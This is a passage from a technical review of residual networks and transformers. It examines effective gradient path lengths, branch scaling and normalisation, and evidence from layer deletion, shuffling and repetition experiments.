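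This matches the number of paths at each length but not the gradient they carry, because gradient also shrinks along the paths of the 23-module network. If r stayed at 0.25, the gradient-weighted average path length would be 4.6 modules instead of 11.5. So the experiment probably removed more of the long-path gradient than Veit and colleagues intended, which makes the good result more impressive.

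However, the retraining changed the forward pass as well as the gradient, because each batch ran through a different random set of only 23 modules. Randomly skipping modules during training, a method known as stochastic depth, can improve accuracy, and this benefit could have offset any harm from losing the long gradient paths. The network also used all 54 modules at test time, so the experiment did not replace a deep network with a shallow one.

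Fagnou and colleagues separate the two changes by running the forward pass through every module, as usual, and shortening only the backward pass. At first, each module receives the gradient from the top of the network as though it had skipped every module in between. In each further round, the method sends every module's current estimate back through that module's function and adds the results along the skip route. After k such rounds, each module has the total gradient from all paths that go through at most k of the modules above it. The method was meant to speed up training, since all the modules can do their part of a round at the same time, but it is also a clean experiment on path length.

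A 110-layer residual network trained this way on CIFAR-10 matched ordinary backpropagation with k = 4. Even k = 0, which sends no gradient through any module's function, gave accuracy of about 85% on the same images. (These 110-layer networks had the original 2015 modules, with a ReLU after each addition, and slightly different layers for shrinking the image.)

A limit of 4 seems to conflict with a range of 5 to 17. In the simple model with r = 0.25, paths of 4 modules or fewer supply only about 1% of the summed norms at the network's input. Two of the points above partly explain the difference. Most modules have far fewer than 53 modules above them, so their paths are shorter. And if the path gradients point in unrelated directions, paths of up to 4 modules supply about 79% of the squared norm even at the input. The long paths may also carry plenty of gradient in the same direction as the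 short ones, in which case leaving them out changes the size of each training step more than its direction. This can be at most part of the explanation, because Fagnou and colleagues found that the short-path gradient did differ in direction from the full one, and that aligning the two took more rounds late in training.

Another way to test the long paths is to build a network without them. Abdi and Nahavandi compared ordinary residual networks with shorter ones that have four functions side by side in each module. The networks in each row below have about the same number of weights, and the errors are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10.

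| Ordinary network | Test error | Network with four functions per module | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 modules | 7.76% | 3 modules | 9.28% |
| 33 modules | 6.33% | 9 modules | 6.29% |
| 54 modules | 6.02% | 14 modules | 5.85% |

No gradient path in the last network goes through more than 14 modules. Unlike the retrained network of Veit and colleagues, this network is also shallow at test time, and it did slightly better than the 54-module network. Cutting the number of modules from 11 to 3 clearly hurt performance, so some depth is necessary even on this task. *Designing Network Design Strategies Through Gradient Path Analysis* (2022) adjusted gradient flow during training to control path length in residual networks, and likewise reports that shortening the gradient paths is important to how well deep networks converge.

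### Short gradient paths and deep computations

These experiments show that gradient from long paths was not needed for good accuracy on small images. They do not establish the much stronger claim that training avoids solutions that need many modules in sequence.

A gradient path describes how a module gets the signal to change, not what the network computes afterwards. With k = 0, no gradient passes through any module's function on its way down. Yet in the forward pass, module 54 still receives a running sum that includes the outputs of the other 53. Module 2 can learn to use a feature that module 1 happens to produce, module 3 can learn to use the result, and so on up the network. The final computation could be 54 steps deep without any module having learned how later modules would respond to its output. But module 1 gets no signal to produce whatever would be most useful to module 2, and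 that may make some deep solutions harder to find.

Conversely, a deep network made only of linear layers computes the same function as a single matrix, however much gradient passes through its long paths. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* gives this example as a limitation of its measure of effective depth. The measure compares two hypothetical training runs from the same starting weights, one with the full gradient and one without the terms that go through λ or more of the learned changes. The effective depth is one more than the largest λ for which some layer's weights differ between the two runs by more than a chosen threshold.

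This is a better question than how much gradient each length supplies, because it concerns what the network learns. The measure required too much computation to calculate exactly, and the estimates for residual networks were much higher than the 10 to 34 layers that Veit and colleagues reported. That is weak evidence for longer paths, since the estimate adds up the sizes of the terms as if they all pointed the same way and also splits each layer differently than they did. The difference does show that the answer can change a lot with the definition.

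### Other image networks

Wu and colleagues repeated the first half of the measurement, the gradient per path, on four trained networks. Long paths produced much smaller gradients than short ones in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and in 101-layer and 152-layer networks on ImageNet, so the decay also occurs with larger images. They did not multiply the gradient per path by the number of paths, so we cannot tell from this result which path lengths dominate the total gradient on ImageNet.

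The fourth network, designed by Wu and colleagues, had fewer but wider modules, and its long and short paths produced more similar gradients. They had used the 17-module limit from the 110-layer network to guide their designs. They considered much deeper networks "over-deepened" because the lower modules get almost no gradient from the top ones except through skip connections, and the network no longer trains as a whole. Their best network had 17 modules and beat much deeper ones on ImageNet.

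The network's success fits the argument but does not prove it, because the network was also much wider. There is also no reason to expect the same limit of 17 in every network, because the mean path length in the simple model, nr/(1 + r), depends on both the number of modules and the strength of each one.

### Transformers

Fagnou and colleagues have come closest to measuring path gradients in transformers. They tested two models with 12 layers, or 24 modules, each. They trained the small GPT-2 model, with 14.5 million weights, from scratch, and further trained RoBERTa, with 124 million weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At different stages of training, they compared the short-path gradient with the full one as they increased k. The number of rounds needed for a good match varied less during training in the transformers than in the image networks. When k was too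 low, the GPT-2 model learned smoothly and at the normal speed but ended with a higher loss, so the longer paths were of some use to it.

Both models needed the altered split, so these results do not give path lengths in the usual sense. For RoBERTa, γ was 0.8, so most of the ordinary skip connection counted as part of the module. Both models are also very small by current standards.

*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) plots the distribution of path lengths in several transformers and describes GPT-3 as focused overwhelmingly on long paths. But these distributions count only the paths that exist, and the 54-module network shows that path counts are a poor guide to the gradient. Emadi trained six transformers of 774 million weights for 2,000 steps each. Three had a clean skip route, and three had layer normalisation on the route, so that no path carried the gradient down unchanged. In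 two of the three without a clean route, learning stalled, and the gradient for the weights was at most 0.000007 throughout the first 34 layers, compared with 0.04 in the last layer. This suggests that the clean route helps the gradient reach the lower layers, but Emadi does not claim that it caused the difference, and he did not sort the gradient by path length.

The best data on large models come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed the exact derivative matrix of every layer in three language models, including the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They then subtracted the skip connection's contribution, the identity matrix, and compared the size of what remained with the size of the full matrix. In Llama this ratio fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones, so no single value of r could describe the model.

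We can use these ratios to estimate roughly how many layers the gradient passes through. If the two parts of each matrix are unrelated, as in the middle row of the table above, the squared ratio is the chance that a path goes through a given layer when paths are weighted by squared norm. The squares range from about 0.93 down to 0.27, so the average path goes through between 9 and 30 of the 32 layers. The same calculation for the image network gave about 3 of 54 modules. By this estimate, the gradient takes much longer paths relative to depth in a large language model than in the image network.

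This estimate could be far off. The ratios average over all directions in the residual stream, while a gradient points in only one. The direction matters because Fernando and Guitchounts found that a small change at the bottom of Llama affects the top through only about 7 effective dimensions out of 4,096. They also computed the matrices for one token at a time, so attention had no other tokens to draw on. If transformer layers cancel part of their skip connections, as Fagnou and colleagues suspect, the two parts of each matrix would also be related.

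## What decides how short the effective paths are?

The effective paths are short mainly because each module adds little to the running sum. How much it adds depends on the network's design, starting weights and training. Designers can lengthen the paths, but networks with hundreds of layers are very hard to train if their paths are long from the start.

Branch scale controls path length because it affects the gradient as well as the output. If we halve a module's output, we also halve the gradient that passes back through the module's function, while the gradient through the skip connection stays the same. In the simple model above, this lowers r, the factor by which each module on a path multiplies the gradient, and so shortens the average path.

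### Normalisation and the growing sum

Batch normalisation makes much deeper residual networks trainable. De and Smith (2020) explained this in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* by calculating how the variance of the running sum (the square of its typical spread) changes with depth at the start of training, when the weights are independent random numbers.

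Without normalisation, standard starting weights give each module's output the same variance as its input. The output and input are uncorrelated, so adding them doubles the variance, and each module contributes half the variance of the sum it passes on.

With normalisation, a module rescales its input to a variance of 1 before applying its weights, so its output has a variance of about 1 however large the running sum is. The running sum therefore has a variance of about ℓ when it enters module ℓ and ℓ + 1 when it leaves. Module ℓ supplies 1/(ℓ + 1) of the total, which is a half for the first module and 1/55 for the 54th. De and Smith checked this in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the variance grew in proportion to depth, at slightly below the predicted rate.

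These shares also give a rough average path length. With random weights, the gradients along different paths point in unrelated directions, so if we weight paths by squared gradient norm, the probability that a path goes through module ℓ is 1/(ℓ + 1). The average path length is the sum of these probabilities. It grows like the logarithm of depth, from 3.6 modules in a 54-module network to 5.8 in a 500-module one. Without normalisation, every probability is 1/2, and the averages are 27 and 250.

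To test whether branch scale was what mattered, De and Smith removed normalisation and multiplied each module's output by a single adjustable number, a method they called SkipInit. The table lists their CIFAR-10 test accuracies, in per cent, with path lengths estimated as above. A 1,000-layer network of this type has about 500 modules.

| Design | Average path at the start, 500 modules | Accuracy, 100 layers | Accuracy, 1,000 layers |
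|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 5.8 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√n | 1.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 0 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Whole sum divided by √2 after each module | 250 | 88.9 | Failed |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 250 | Failed | Failed |

Dividing the whole sum by √2 keeps its variance constant, so the signal does not explode in the forward pass. But each module still supplies half of the sum, and the 1,000-layer network failed to train. A stable signal was therefore not enough, and the modules also had to be small relative to the running sum.

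*Fixup Initialization* (2019) had already shown how to train residual networks without normalisation. According to Dherin and Munn, the scaling factors in such methods first came from studying the optimiser's steps or from an analogy with batch normalisation, and only later from expanding the network into paths.

When each module's multiplier starts at 0, only the path that skips every module initially carries any gradient to the input. These networks still ended up about as accurate as the others, because gradient descent can raise the multipliers, which lets the effective paths lengthen during training.

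### Do the paths lengthen during training?

In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) used a model from the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets) to write the loss as a sum of random terms, grouped by path length. In a network of p layers, each with its own skip connection except the first, the terms for paths of k layers have a coefficient proportional to C(p − 1, k − 1)βᵏ. Because β grows with the overall size of the network's weights, larger weights shift the balance towards longer paths.

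This is nearly the same formula as in the simple model, with β in place of r, so the most important path length is about β/(1 + β) of the network's depth. With common starting weights, β equals the fraction of ReLUs that are switched on. This fraction is less than 1, so the most important paths are shorter than half the depth. In a 100-layer network, the most important paths would be about 10 layers long for β = 0.1, 34 for β = 0.5 and 67 for β = 2.

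Doubling all the weights multiplies the contribution of a k-layer path by 2ᵏ, so long paths gain the most. Littwin and Wolf argued that training causes this kind of growth. In their account, short paths dominate at first and reduce the loss. Once the short paths have nearly stopped improving, most of the remaining gradient comes from longer paths. For a simplified network with one skip connection, Littwin and Wolf proved that the next training steps then increase the scale parameters of the skipped layers. The network would therefore be easy to train at first and become effectively deeper later.

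Their experimental evidence was slight. The scale parameters of batch normalisation rose during training in a 10-layer network that learned to classify points from 50 bell-shaped clusters, and the weights grew in a network without normalisation. Neither experiment measured the gradient along paths of different lengths. The theory also treats the ReLUs as switching on independently of one another, which is not true of real networks.

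Normalisation also cancels much of the effect. If every module's scale parameter doubles, the outputs double, but so does their contribution to the running sum, and later modules divide by this larger sum. In De and Smith's calculation, equal growth in all modules can raise module ℓ's share only from 1/(ℓ + 1) towards 1/ℓ, which would lengthen the average path in a 54-module network from 3.6 modules to at most 4.6. A larger change would need later modules to grow faster than earlier ones, or gradients that align instead of pointing in unrelated directions.

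Fagnou and colleagues needed longer paths to match the full gradient late in training, so the effective paths probably do lengthen, as Littwin and Wolf claim. But the growth of the scale parameters is a weak explanation for this.

### Transformers and the "curse of depth"

Most language models normalise the input to each module, a design known as pre-norm, so their running sum also grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L earlier outputs each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √L, and the next module needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. In trained models, deeper modules do produce larger outputs, probably because the learned scales in their normalisation layers grow. Later modules can therefore regain some of their influence during training.

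In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report that deeper layers in current models contribute much less than earlier ones. They call this the "curse" and attribute it to pre-norm. Each layer's derivative is the identity plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/σ and 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the running sum. These terms vanish much more slowly if σ² grows linearly than if it grows exponentially, in which case late layers do little more than pass on their input.

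Sun and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but they prove only that it is between linear and exponential. In their formula, σ² is multiplied by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer. With all constants set to 1, σ² grows roughly as ℓ²/4, which is far slower than exponential.

A large variance is also ambiguous evidence. σ² can grow faster than linearly only if later modules produce larger outputs, or outputs that align with the existing sum. If their outputs are larger, they have more influence than De and Smith's calculation implies. In Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements, the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at least, were not close to doing nothing.

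Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that the position of normalisation matters. They trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in this respect. In the pre-norm model, they could remove most of the layers after the first with little harm. In the post-norm model, which normalised the running sum after each addition, the early layers were dispensable and the later ones important. This makes sense because post-norm shrinks all the earlier contributions each time a module adds a new one.

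However, post-norm did not scale. At 250 million parameters, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 1,410, compared with 22 for pre-norm. At the start of training, a post-norm module supplies a large share of the sum it passes on. This is much like the modules in De and Smith's network that divided the sum by √2, and that network also failed when it was deep.

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-norm but divides the normalised input of each module in layer ℓ by √ℓ. It lowered perplexity at all four sizes in their main comparison:

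| Parameters | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, it held the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 under pre-norm, and removing deep layers did more damage than it did under pre-norm.

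It is less clear whether LayerNorm Scaling works by making late layers matter more. It shrinks the input to late modules, which shrinks their output, so at the start of training they contribute an even smaller share of the sum. Any gain in their influence must come during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such gain on three measures of depth use, and reported that the method concentrated computation in earlier layers.

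The improvement in perplexity may also depend on the training settings. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method at a given model size. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. In its tests, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512.

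Shrinking the modules' outputs does not always help either. Adding SkipInit's multipliers to the 130-million-parameter model worsened its perplexity from 26.73 to 27.41. De and Smith had used these multipliers in place of normalisation in their image networks, but this model used both, so its modules' outputs may have started out too small.

### Scaling by 1/√L or 1/L

Another way to set the branch scale is to multiply every module's output by the same power of depth:

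y = x + L^(−α) f(x),

where L is the depth and α is between ½ and 1. With α = ½ the multiplier is 1/√L, the largest that keeps the signal stable when the starting weights are random and independent. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1 because of what happens inside each module during training.

Their example is a module that multiplies a single number h by one weight, W₁, and then by another, W₂. It adds L^(−α)W₂W₁h to the running sum. For L modules together to change the output by a moderate amount, each should change it by about 1/L, which requires each weight to change by about L^(α−1). Write ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ for these changes. The new product is

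(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The two terms with a single change each have the intended effect of about 1/L. The last term is L^(α−1) times as large. For α = 1 this ratio is 1, so the last term matters at any depth. For α = ½ it is 1/√L, or a tenth at L = 100, so the last term becomes negligible relative to the other two as the network gets deeper.

The last term is the part of the update that depends on the changes to both weights together. Without it, the module's output changes only in proportion to the changes in its weights, and its internal features stay close to their random starting values, which is known as lazy learning. A deep network of lazy modules can still compute complicated functions, because each module works on the results of earlier ones, but the nonlinear layers inside each module contribute less than they could.

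Chizat (2025) derived the same boundary for more general networks in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*. If the running sum has D numbers and each module has M hidden units, the critical branch scale is proportional to √D/(LM), or to 1/L when D and M are fixed. Above this scale, the modules become lazy. Well below it, they train as though their output weights had started at zero, so hidden units in the same layer that start with the same input weights stay identical.

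Chizat also proved that at a scale of 1/L, a network approaches a fixed limit as it gets deeper. After a given number of training steps, its distance from that limit is at most proportional to

1/L + 1/√(LM).

The second part depends only on the product of depth and width, so doubling the number of layers reduces it as much as doubling their width. In this respect extra layers act like extra width, making an average more accurate without lengthening the computation. However, the limit's state still changes continuously with depth, and each change depends on the changes before it, so the limit is not a shallow network. Chizat's experiments matched the formula closely but used small networks and only ten random training examples.

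A very deep network can therefore make good use of its depth without having long paths. As in the expansion in powers of λ, the typical path length does not grow with L if each module's effect stays proportional to 1/L, even when training aligns the modules.

Dey and colleagues tested the rules on language models with about 1.5 billion parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They made the deeper models narrower to keep the number of parameters about the same. The figures are losses on text not used in training.

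| Multiplier on module outputs | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/L | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Compared with no multiplier, the 1/L rule saved 11.8% of the training computation at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179. It also reduced the penalty for extreme depth from 0.084 to 0.044, but the 32-layer model was still better than the 179-layer one.

Some of this advantage comes from easier tuning. Dey and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate on a 2-layer model and carried them over to deeper ones. The best settings stayed the same up to 128 layers only with the 1/L rule, so models using other rules may have trained with settings that no longer suited them. The experiment shows that 1/L is the more practical rule for these transformers, but it does not isolate the harm done by lazy learning.

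Dherin and Munn found the opposite in deep image networks without normalisation, where 1/√n gave higher accuracy than 1/n. Learning rates could explain part of the conflict. In Chizat's analysis of plain gradient descent, the modules' learning rate must grow in proportion to depth with a scale of 1/L, but can stay constant with 1/√L. Using a single learning rate for the whole network would then favour 1/√L. The two studies also differ in data, architecture and optimiser, so neither rule is best in general.

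### Designs that change how layers add up

The scaling rules above keep the plain sum, and some developers have built them into large models. For example, *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a language model that normalises each module's input and output, with output scales initialised in proportion to 1/depth.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rescaling the running sum after each module to prevent it from growing. This helps with numerical stability but does not by itself give later modules more influence. If all outputs have the same size and unrelated directions, the nth output still supplies 1/n of the variance, as in an ordinary sum. The next module also begins with a normalisation that removes differences in overall size, so the rescaling leaves that module's input essentially unchanged.

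Hyper-connections, which keep several copies of the running sum, can change these proportions. In *DeepSeek-V4*'s formula, one set of learned weights controls which copies a module reads, another mixes the copies, and a third controls which copies receive the module's output. Suppose there are four copies and modules write to them in turn. Each copy then contains a quarter of the earlier outputs, so a new output makes up about four times as large a share of the copy it joins. This arrangement is impossible with a single running sum, though a model with hyper-connections may not learn it.

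Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average of the starting vector and all earlier outputs. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer sets the weights by comparing its learned query vector with every earlier output. The weights add up to 1, so a recent output can have a large weight no matter how many came before it.

This lets the model learn how long its paths are. We can trace a path backwards from layer 100 by choosing an earlier output at each step, with probability equal to its weight. The path goes through about 5 layers on average if all the weights are equal, and through all 100 if each layer reads only the output just before it.

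Some models may stay close to the equal-weight case. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the largest weight in deeper layers was only about 0.2. They attribute this to the layers weighting running totals, which are all similar. When the layers instead weighted the changes made by individual modules, the largest weight rose to about 0.6, and perplexity improved by 1.7% to 8.2% across a range of model sizes. The formula in *Depth Memory* already weights individual outputs, so the criticism may not apply to every version of the method.

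*DepthBench* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of whether such designs make deeper layers matter more. It measures how much skipping one layer changes what later layers add, and how interchangeable the layers are. Deep layers continued to do distinct things with hyper-connections, their constrained version and attention residuals, but became increasingly similar in the other designs. The new designs therefore seem to make better use of late layers. This doesn't imply longer effective paths, because a later layer may respond strongly to an earlier one without the gradient passing through many layers in a row.

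*LayerRoPE* also reports that widening the residual stream worked better than damping it. Its design had the lowest loss at every depth up to 512 layers. *Multi-Gate Residuals* found that pre-norm models had weak gradients in deep layers and very large ones in shallow layers. Both attention residuals and the paper's own learned gates evened out these gradients. Each of these papers promotes the design that did best in its tests, but they agree that the plain pre-norm sum limits deep layers.

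Design therefore almost entirely determines how short the paths are at the start of training, since normalisation or a single multiplier can move the average from half of all modules to nearly none. Designers choose short paths because the alternatives fail at great depth. They have less control over path length after training, because training changes the scales and directions of the modules' outputs. The training schedule also matters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that models which gained layers during training used their depth more than models trained at full depth from the start. Short paths in a trained network are poor evidence that gradient descent itself prefers shallow solutions, because most of these networks had short paths by design before training began.

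## Why does deleting one layer do so little damage?

Deleting one module from a deep residual network usually does little damage because each module makes only a small change to the running sum, and later modules can still use the sum without it. Veit and colleagues saw this resilience as evidence that the network behaves like an ensemble of paths. Iterative refinement, in which successive modules make small corrections to one estimate, would also produce it. Experiments that repeat or swap modules separate these explanations better than deletion does, and neither explanation fits all the results.

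### Deleting modules from image networks

In the deletion experiment described earlier, Veit and colleagues removed a module's function f and kept its skip connection, so that y = x + f(x) became y = x. Their plain network was a 15-layer VGG-type network with the same number of channels throughout, so that they could remove any layer. Deleting any one layer raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

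In the 54-module residual network, only deleting the downsampling modules did noticeable damage, and even that was modest. These modules shrink the image between stages, which are groups of modules that work at the same image size. The results were similar for a 200-layer network with 66 modules, trained on ImageNet, except that its downsampling modules mattered more.

Deleting a layer does more damage in VGG partly because it changes the next layer's input more. The next VGG layer's whole input is replaced with something it never received in training, whereas removing a residual module only subtracts f(x), the term that module added, from the next module's input. In De and Smith's calculation for the start of training, the 50th module supplies about 2% of the variance of the sum it passes on.

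*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) describes a gentler test: resetting one layer's weights to their initial values instead of deleting the layer. In VGG networks, the lower layers were sensitive to this but the upper ones were robust. A plain network can therefore depend on a layer being present but depend little on what that layer learned. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread across the stages, and some modules were robust even to new random weights.

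Resilience also depends on the task. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber had already run a similar experiment on 50-layer highway networks in *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), closing all the gates in one layer so that it only copied its input. In a network trained on handwritten digits, closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect on the training error. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, closing any one of roughly the first 40 layers did noticeable damage.

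Skip connections make it possible for a network to lose layers with little damage, but how many it can lose also depends on its depth and training. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed layers from transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens, starting with the layers that changed their input least. ViT-Base, which has 12 layers, lost 7 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy when they removed one layer, and fell from 80.3% to 3.3% when they removed four. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, tolerated about twice as many removals. DINOv2, which has 40 layers, kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten.

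### Counting the surviving paths

Veit and colleagues explained their results by counting paths. Deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path, while deleting one module from a 54-module residual network leaves half of its 2⁵⁴ paths intact.

The fraction that survives depends on path length. A path survives only if it goes through none of the deleted modules. If we delete d of n modules, a surviving path of length x must choose all its x modules from the n − d that remain, so the fraction of paths of that length that survive is

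C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

For one deletion, this simplifies to (n − x)/n. With n = 54 and x = 11, near the middle of the range of effective path lengths, the fraction is 43/54, or about 80%. The table gives the fraction for other cases.

| Path length in modules | After 1 deletion | After 10 deletions | After 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 53% | 24% |
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
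| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |

When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 random modules, the error rose from about 6% to about 20%. They called this a slight drop in performance, although it more than tripled the number of mistakes. Deleting 20 modules did severe damage. In between, the error rose smoothly, which they considered typical of an ensemble.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" argues that ten deletions do limited harm because many of the effective paths survive. About 7.7 billion of the 96 billion paths of length 11 do remain, but that is only 8%. If accuracy depended on the fraction of paths that survived, we would expect ten deletions to do much more damage. If it depended on the number that survived, as in an ensemble of independent models, then 20 deletions should do almost no damage, because about 286 million paths of length 11 would still be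 left.

The pattern would make more sense if the paths that matter were shorter. About half of 3-module paths survive 10 deletions, and about a quarter survive 20. The paths that matter would average about 3 modules if the gradients along different paths pointed in unrelated directions. But the paths that matter for training need not be the ones that matter for prediction, since only the gradient is an exact sum over paths.

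A more basic problem with path counting is that it treats all modules alike. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, compared many ways of skipping modules in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With 37 of the 54 modules skipped, the best and worst choices differed in accuracy by 49.61 percentage points. Every choice of 37 leaves the same number of paths of each length, so the difference must come from what the particular modules do.

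In one of Viespoli and Nanni's tests, removing more modules did less damage. Removing ten whole layers of DINOv2, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module, preserved 98.4% of its accuracy. Removing ten attention modules alone preserved 83.7%, and removing ten feed-forward modules alone preserved 89.5%. Yet removing the whole layers leaves only about a thousandth as many paths as either of the other removals. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Viespoli and Nanni ranked whole layers and single modules separately and so removed them from different places. A plausible explanation is that the two modules in a layer work as a pair, so removing one gives the other an input it cannot use properly.

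### Refining one estimate

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that the modules in a stage all work on the same set of features. The first module makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the rest improve it. New kinds of features appear only in the next stage. On this account, deleting a module gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features, whereas deleting a VGG layer means the next layer receives different features from those it was trained on.

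They express this as a condition on averages. Let A be the value a feature is converging to and aₖ its value after module k. Both depend on the image, but the average of aₖ − A over all images should be zero for every k. Each module's output should therefore also average zero, so that modules refine a feature without shifting its average.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ImageNet network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from one module to the next. The last stage tended to underestimate the final values. They also reproduce an example of one filter across three successive modules. At the first module, three of the nine image patches that activated the filter most were light sources and six were shiny reflections. By later modules, eight of the nine were reflections.

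The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement than it may seem. If we take the stage's own output as the final value A, the error after module k is minus the sum of what the remaining modules add. That sum usually gets smaller as fewer modules remain, whether they are refining an estimate or adding unrelated numbers. The filter example is more specific to refinement, but it covers only one filter.

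Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement through the loss instead. If a module adds a small f(h) to the running sum h, the loss L changes by approximately

L(h + f(h)) − L(h) ≈ f(h) · ∂L/∂h.

The loss falls if this product is negative, which happens when f(h) points at least partly against the gradient. Each module then resembles a step of gradient descent, but it changes the running sum for one image instead of the network's weights.

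In four residual networks, the measured cosine of the angle between f(h) and the gradient was negative for every module, and more negative for later ones. For the last module of the 110-layer network it was about −0.1. That is a weak alignment, but its magnitude is about six times that of the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of the running sum at that point.

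However, a negative cosine does not rule out ensemble averaging. A useful ensemble member also lowers the loss, so its output would point against the gradient too. The result shows that modules help directly, but it does not show whether they correct one another.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found clearer evidence that modules have different roles. In a 10-module network that kept the image at one size throughout, the first module changed the running sum by up to twice its original length. Deleting the first few modules was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones did little damage. A 30-module network that shrank the image by simple averaging behaved similarly. The 110-layer network had no such critical modules, but it had two learned convolutions on its main route, where the image size changed. These apparently did what the early modules did in the other networks, so each network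 computed some new features before refining them.

### Predictions about shuffling and repetition

An example shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the running sum starts at 0. In a refining network, each of ten modules removes half the remaining error, so they add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and reach 0.999. If we delete one, the other nine still reach 0.998, because each later module halves the larger error it now receives. In an averaging network, each of ten modules adds its own noisy estimate of about 0.1. If we delete one, the sum is about 0.9, which is probably still enough to choose the right class.

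Shuffling the modules harms neither network. Applying the last module 16 more times moves the refining network even closer to 1, but the averaging network overshoots to about 2.6, because 17 copies of the last module's error outweigh the errors that used to cancel it.

| Change | Ensemble averaging | Iterative refinement | Compositional use of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a module | Little damage, similar for all modules | Little damage after the first rough estimate | Severe damage |
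| Shuffle modules | Little damage | Little damage within a stage | Severe damage |
| Repeat the last module | Growing error | No harm, perhaps a small gain | Probably severe damage |

Veit and colleagues tested shuffling by swapping random pairs of modules in their 54-module network. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is intact and falls as more pairs are out of order. The error rose smoothly as the disorder increased. However, they swapped only modules that handled data of the same size and left the downsampling modules in place, so the stages always came in the right order. The result fits both averaging and refinement, and does not rule out that the network uses depth compositionally between stages.

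Shuffling can be far more harmful in vision transformers. *LayerShuffle* (2024) reports that running the layers of a normally trained ViT-B/16 in arbitrary order reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 82.61% to 0.13%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance. Training with random layer orders raised accuracy to about 63% in arbitrary order, but lowered it to about 75% in the normal order. Some of the contrast with Veit and colleagues' result arises because arbitrary reordering is much harsher than a few swaps within a stage.

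In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of a DINOv2 model into consecutive phases, within which the token vectors changed relatively little. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using one from a different phase made the model collapse. They then trained a copy with only two distinct layers, one for each phase, applied repeatedly. It recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and a version with three distinct layers recovered 98%.

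This supports a combination of refinement and composition, in which the steps within a phase are similar but each phase does different work. It does not imply that the model needs only two steps, because the copy takes as many steps as the original. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) also notes that the copies still perform worse than the models they imitate, so the layers within a phase are not fully interchangeable.

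*Residual Alignment* (2024) found evidence for the same conclusion in a trained 34-layer convolutional network. The strongest directions of different modules' derivative matrices lined up, so the modules responded to, and changed, similar features. The alignment disappeared without skip connections.

Repeating a module is the most direct way to distinguish refinement from averaging. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last module of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. The running sum exploded until they scaled down the module's output. Accuracy then rose from 43% to 53% on borderline images, whose predictions a small change in probability could reverse. But only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was about five images, and the average test loss got worse. The scaling also makes this a lenient test, because repeating almost any module is harmless if its output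 is small enough.

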